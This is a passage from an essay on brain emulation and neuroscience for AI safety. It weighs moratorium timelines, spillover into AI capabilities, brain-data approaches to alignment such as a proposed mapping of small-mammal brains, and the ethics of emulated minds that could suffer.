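The result depends heavily on the estimate that early work on plasticity and small animals would save 0.3 months. If it saved six months instead, the chance of a pause collapsing within that time could be as high as 25%. The 1% is also a guess, and a serious AI accident could make a moratorium much more likely.

The calculation leaves out spillover from emulation research into AI. On the same rough figures, $100 million brings emulation forward by nine days and advanced AI by almost one day. Faster AI would leave less time for safety research whether or not there was a moratorium, but the nine days would matter in only about one case in a hundred. Even a small amount of spillover could therefore outweigh the benefit.

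### Benefits short of an emulation

Some neuroscience could make AI safer without producing an emulation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, observes that people usually cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore without taking fatal risks and cooperate. It evaluates several ways to give AI similar strengths. Developers could fine-tune models on brain recordings, build sensory and motor systems that imitate real brains and bodies, or copy features of the brain's architecture. They could also use neuroscientists' methods to study what happens inside artificial networks.

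Vision research provides some evidence that brain data can help. In 2023 Joel Dapello and colleagues trained image-recognition networks both to label pictures and to match recordings from a visual area of macaque brains. The networks became harder to fool with deliberately altered images, and their behaviour became more like people's. However, resistance to altered images is very different from honesty or concern for others. In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a model of the mouse visual cortex that could predict neurons' responses to new types of image. The model gives researchers a better way to study visual processing, but the study didn't test AI safety.

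Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, propose to study social motivation more directly. Developers now train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which may change how a model behaves without changing its underlying goals. Marblestone and Payne hope that the circuits behind bonding, parenting and play could suggest better reward signals. They ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map five small mammals' brains:

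- a male and a female mouse
- a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs
- a tree shrew, which is closer to primates and highly territorial
- a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies

These species would be difficult to compare because they differ in many ways besides their social behaviour. If researchers had only one brain from most species, they couldn't easily tell a species difference from an individual one. Byrnes suspects that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. A circuit that makes mole-rats cooperate with their own colony could also be a poor model for an AI that has to treat everyone fairly.

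Marblestone and Payne also have a stake in the proposal, since Payne leads a company-like research organisation that develops brain-mapping technology and Marblestone co-founded its parent organisation. But the maps would help researchers study conditions such as autism and depression even if they contributed nothing to AI. A programme that started in 2027 would finish around the end of 2031, possibly too late for the first human-level AI. Some results could arrive sooner, since the plan is to release a male mouse connectome after two years and begin labelling reward circuits in the third.

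This research is more likely than an emulated human to affect AI in time. It also has a spillover risk, because a better understanding of reward could make AI more capable as well as better behaved. Fine-tuning on brain data and copying the brain's architecture carry the same risk.

### Suffering along the way

Research on emulation could harm the minds it creates long before anyone emulates a healthy human. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposes that researchers assume an emulation could have any mental property of the original, and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then deserve the same protection as a living one. Virtual animals could replace some laboratory animals, but this would do less good if the virtual ones could suffer too.

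Copying emulations could cause a great deal of suffering. If a team tested 100 versions of a mouse emulation for 1,000 simulated days each, the mice would live through about 270 years in total. Sandberg points out that researchers could give virtual animals perfect painkillers by blocking activity in the simulated pain system. This would not work in experiments that depend on normal pain or fear, and researchers would eventually have to test both in an emulation meant to match a real mouse.

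Leaving out biological detail could make an emulation's suffering worse. Endorphins, some of the brain's own painkillers, are neuropeptides. An emulation that had the wiring for pain but lacked neuropeptides might feel pain without the usual relief, or it might feel nothing at all. Its behaviour might not show which, because a faulty emulation could be in pain but unable to cry out, or could cry out without feeling anything.

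Participants in the Foresight Institute workshop also worried about failed human uploads, and called for standards for recognising sentience in emulations. Robert Long told the workshop that sentience is easier to recognise in emulations than in other AI systems, because emulations are so similar to humans. A volunteer could agree to the scan, but nobody could tell them what a damaged copy would experience. The copy might wake up in pain, terrified or unable to communicate.

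The makers of a damaged emulation could pause it and keep the saved state until they knew how to repair it, which would avoid both continued suffering and permanent deletion. But they might have to run the damaged mind again, perhaps thousands of times, to find the fault.
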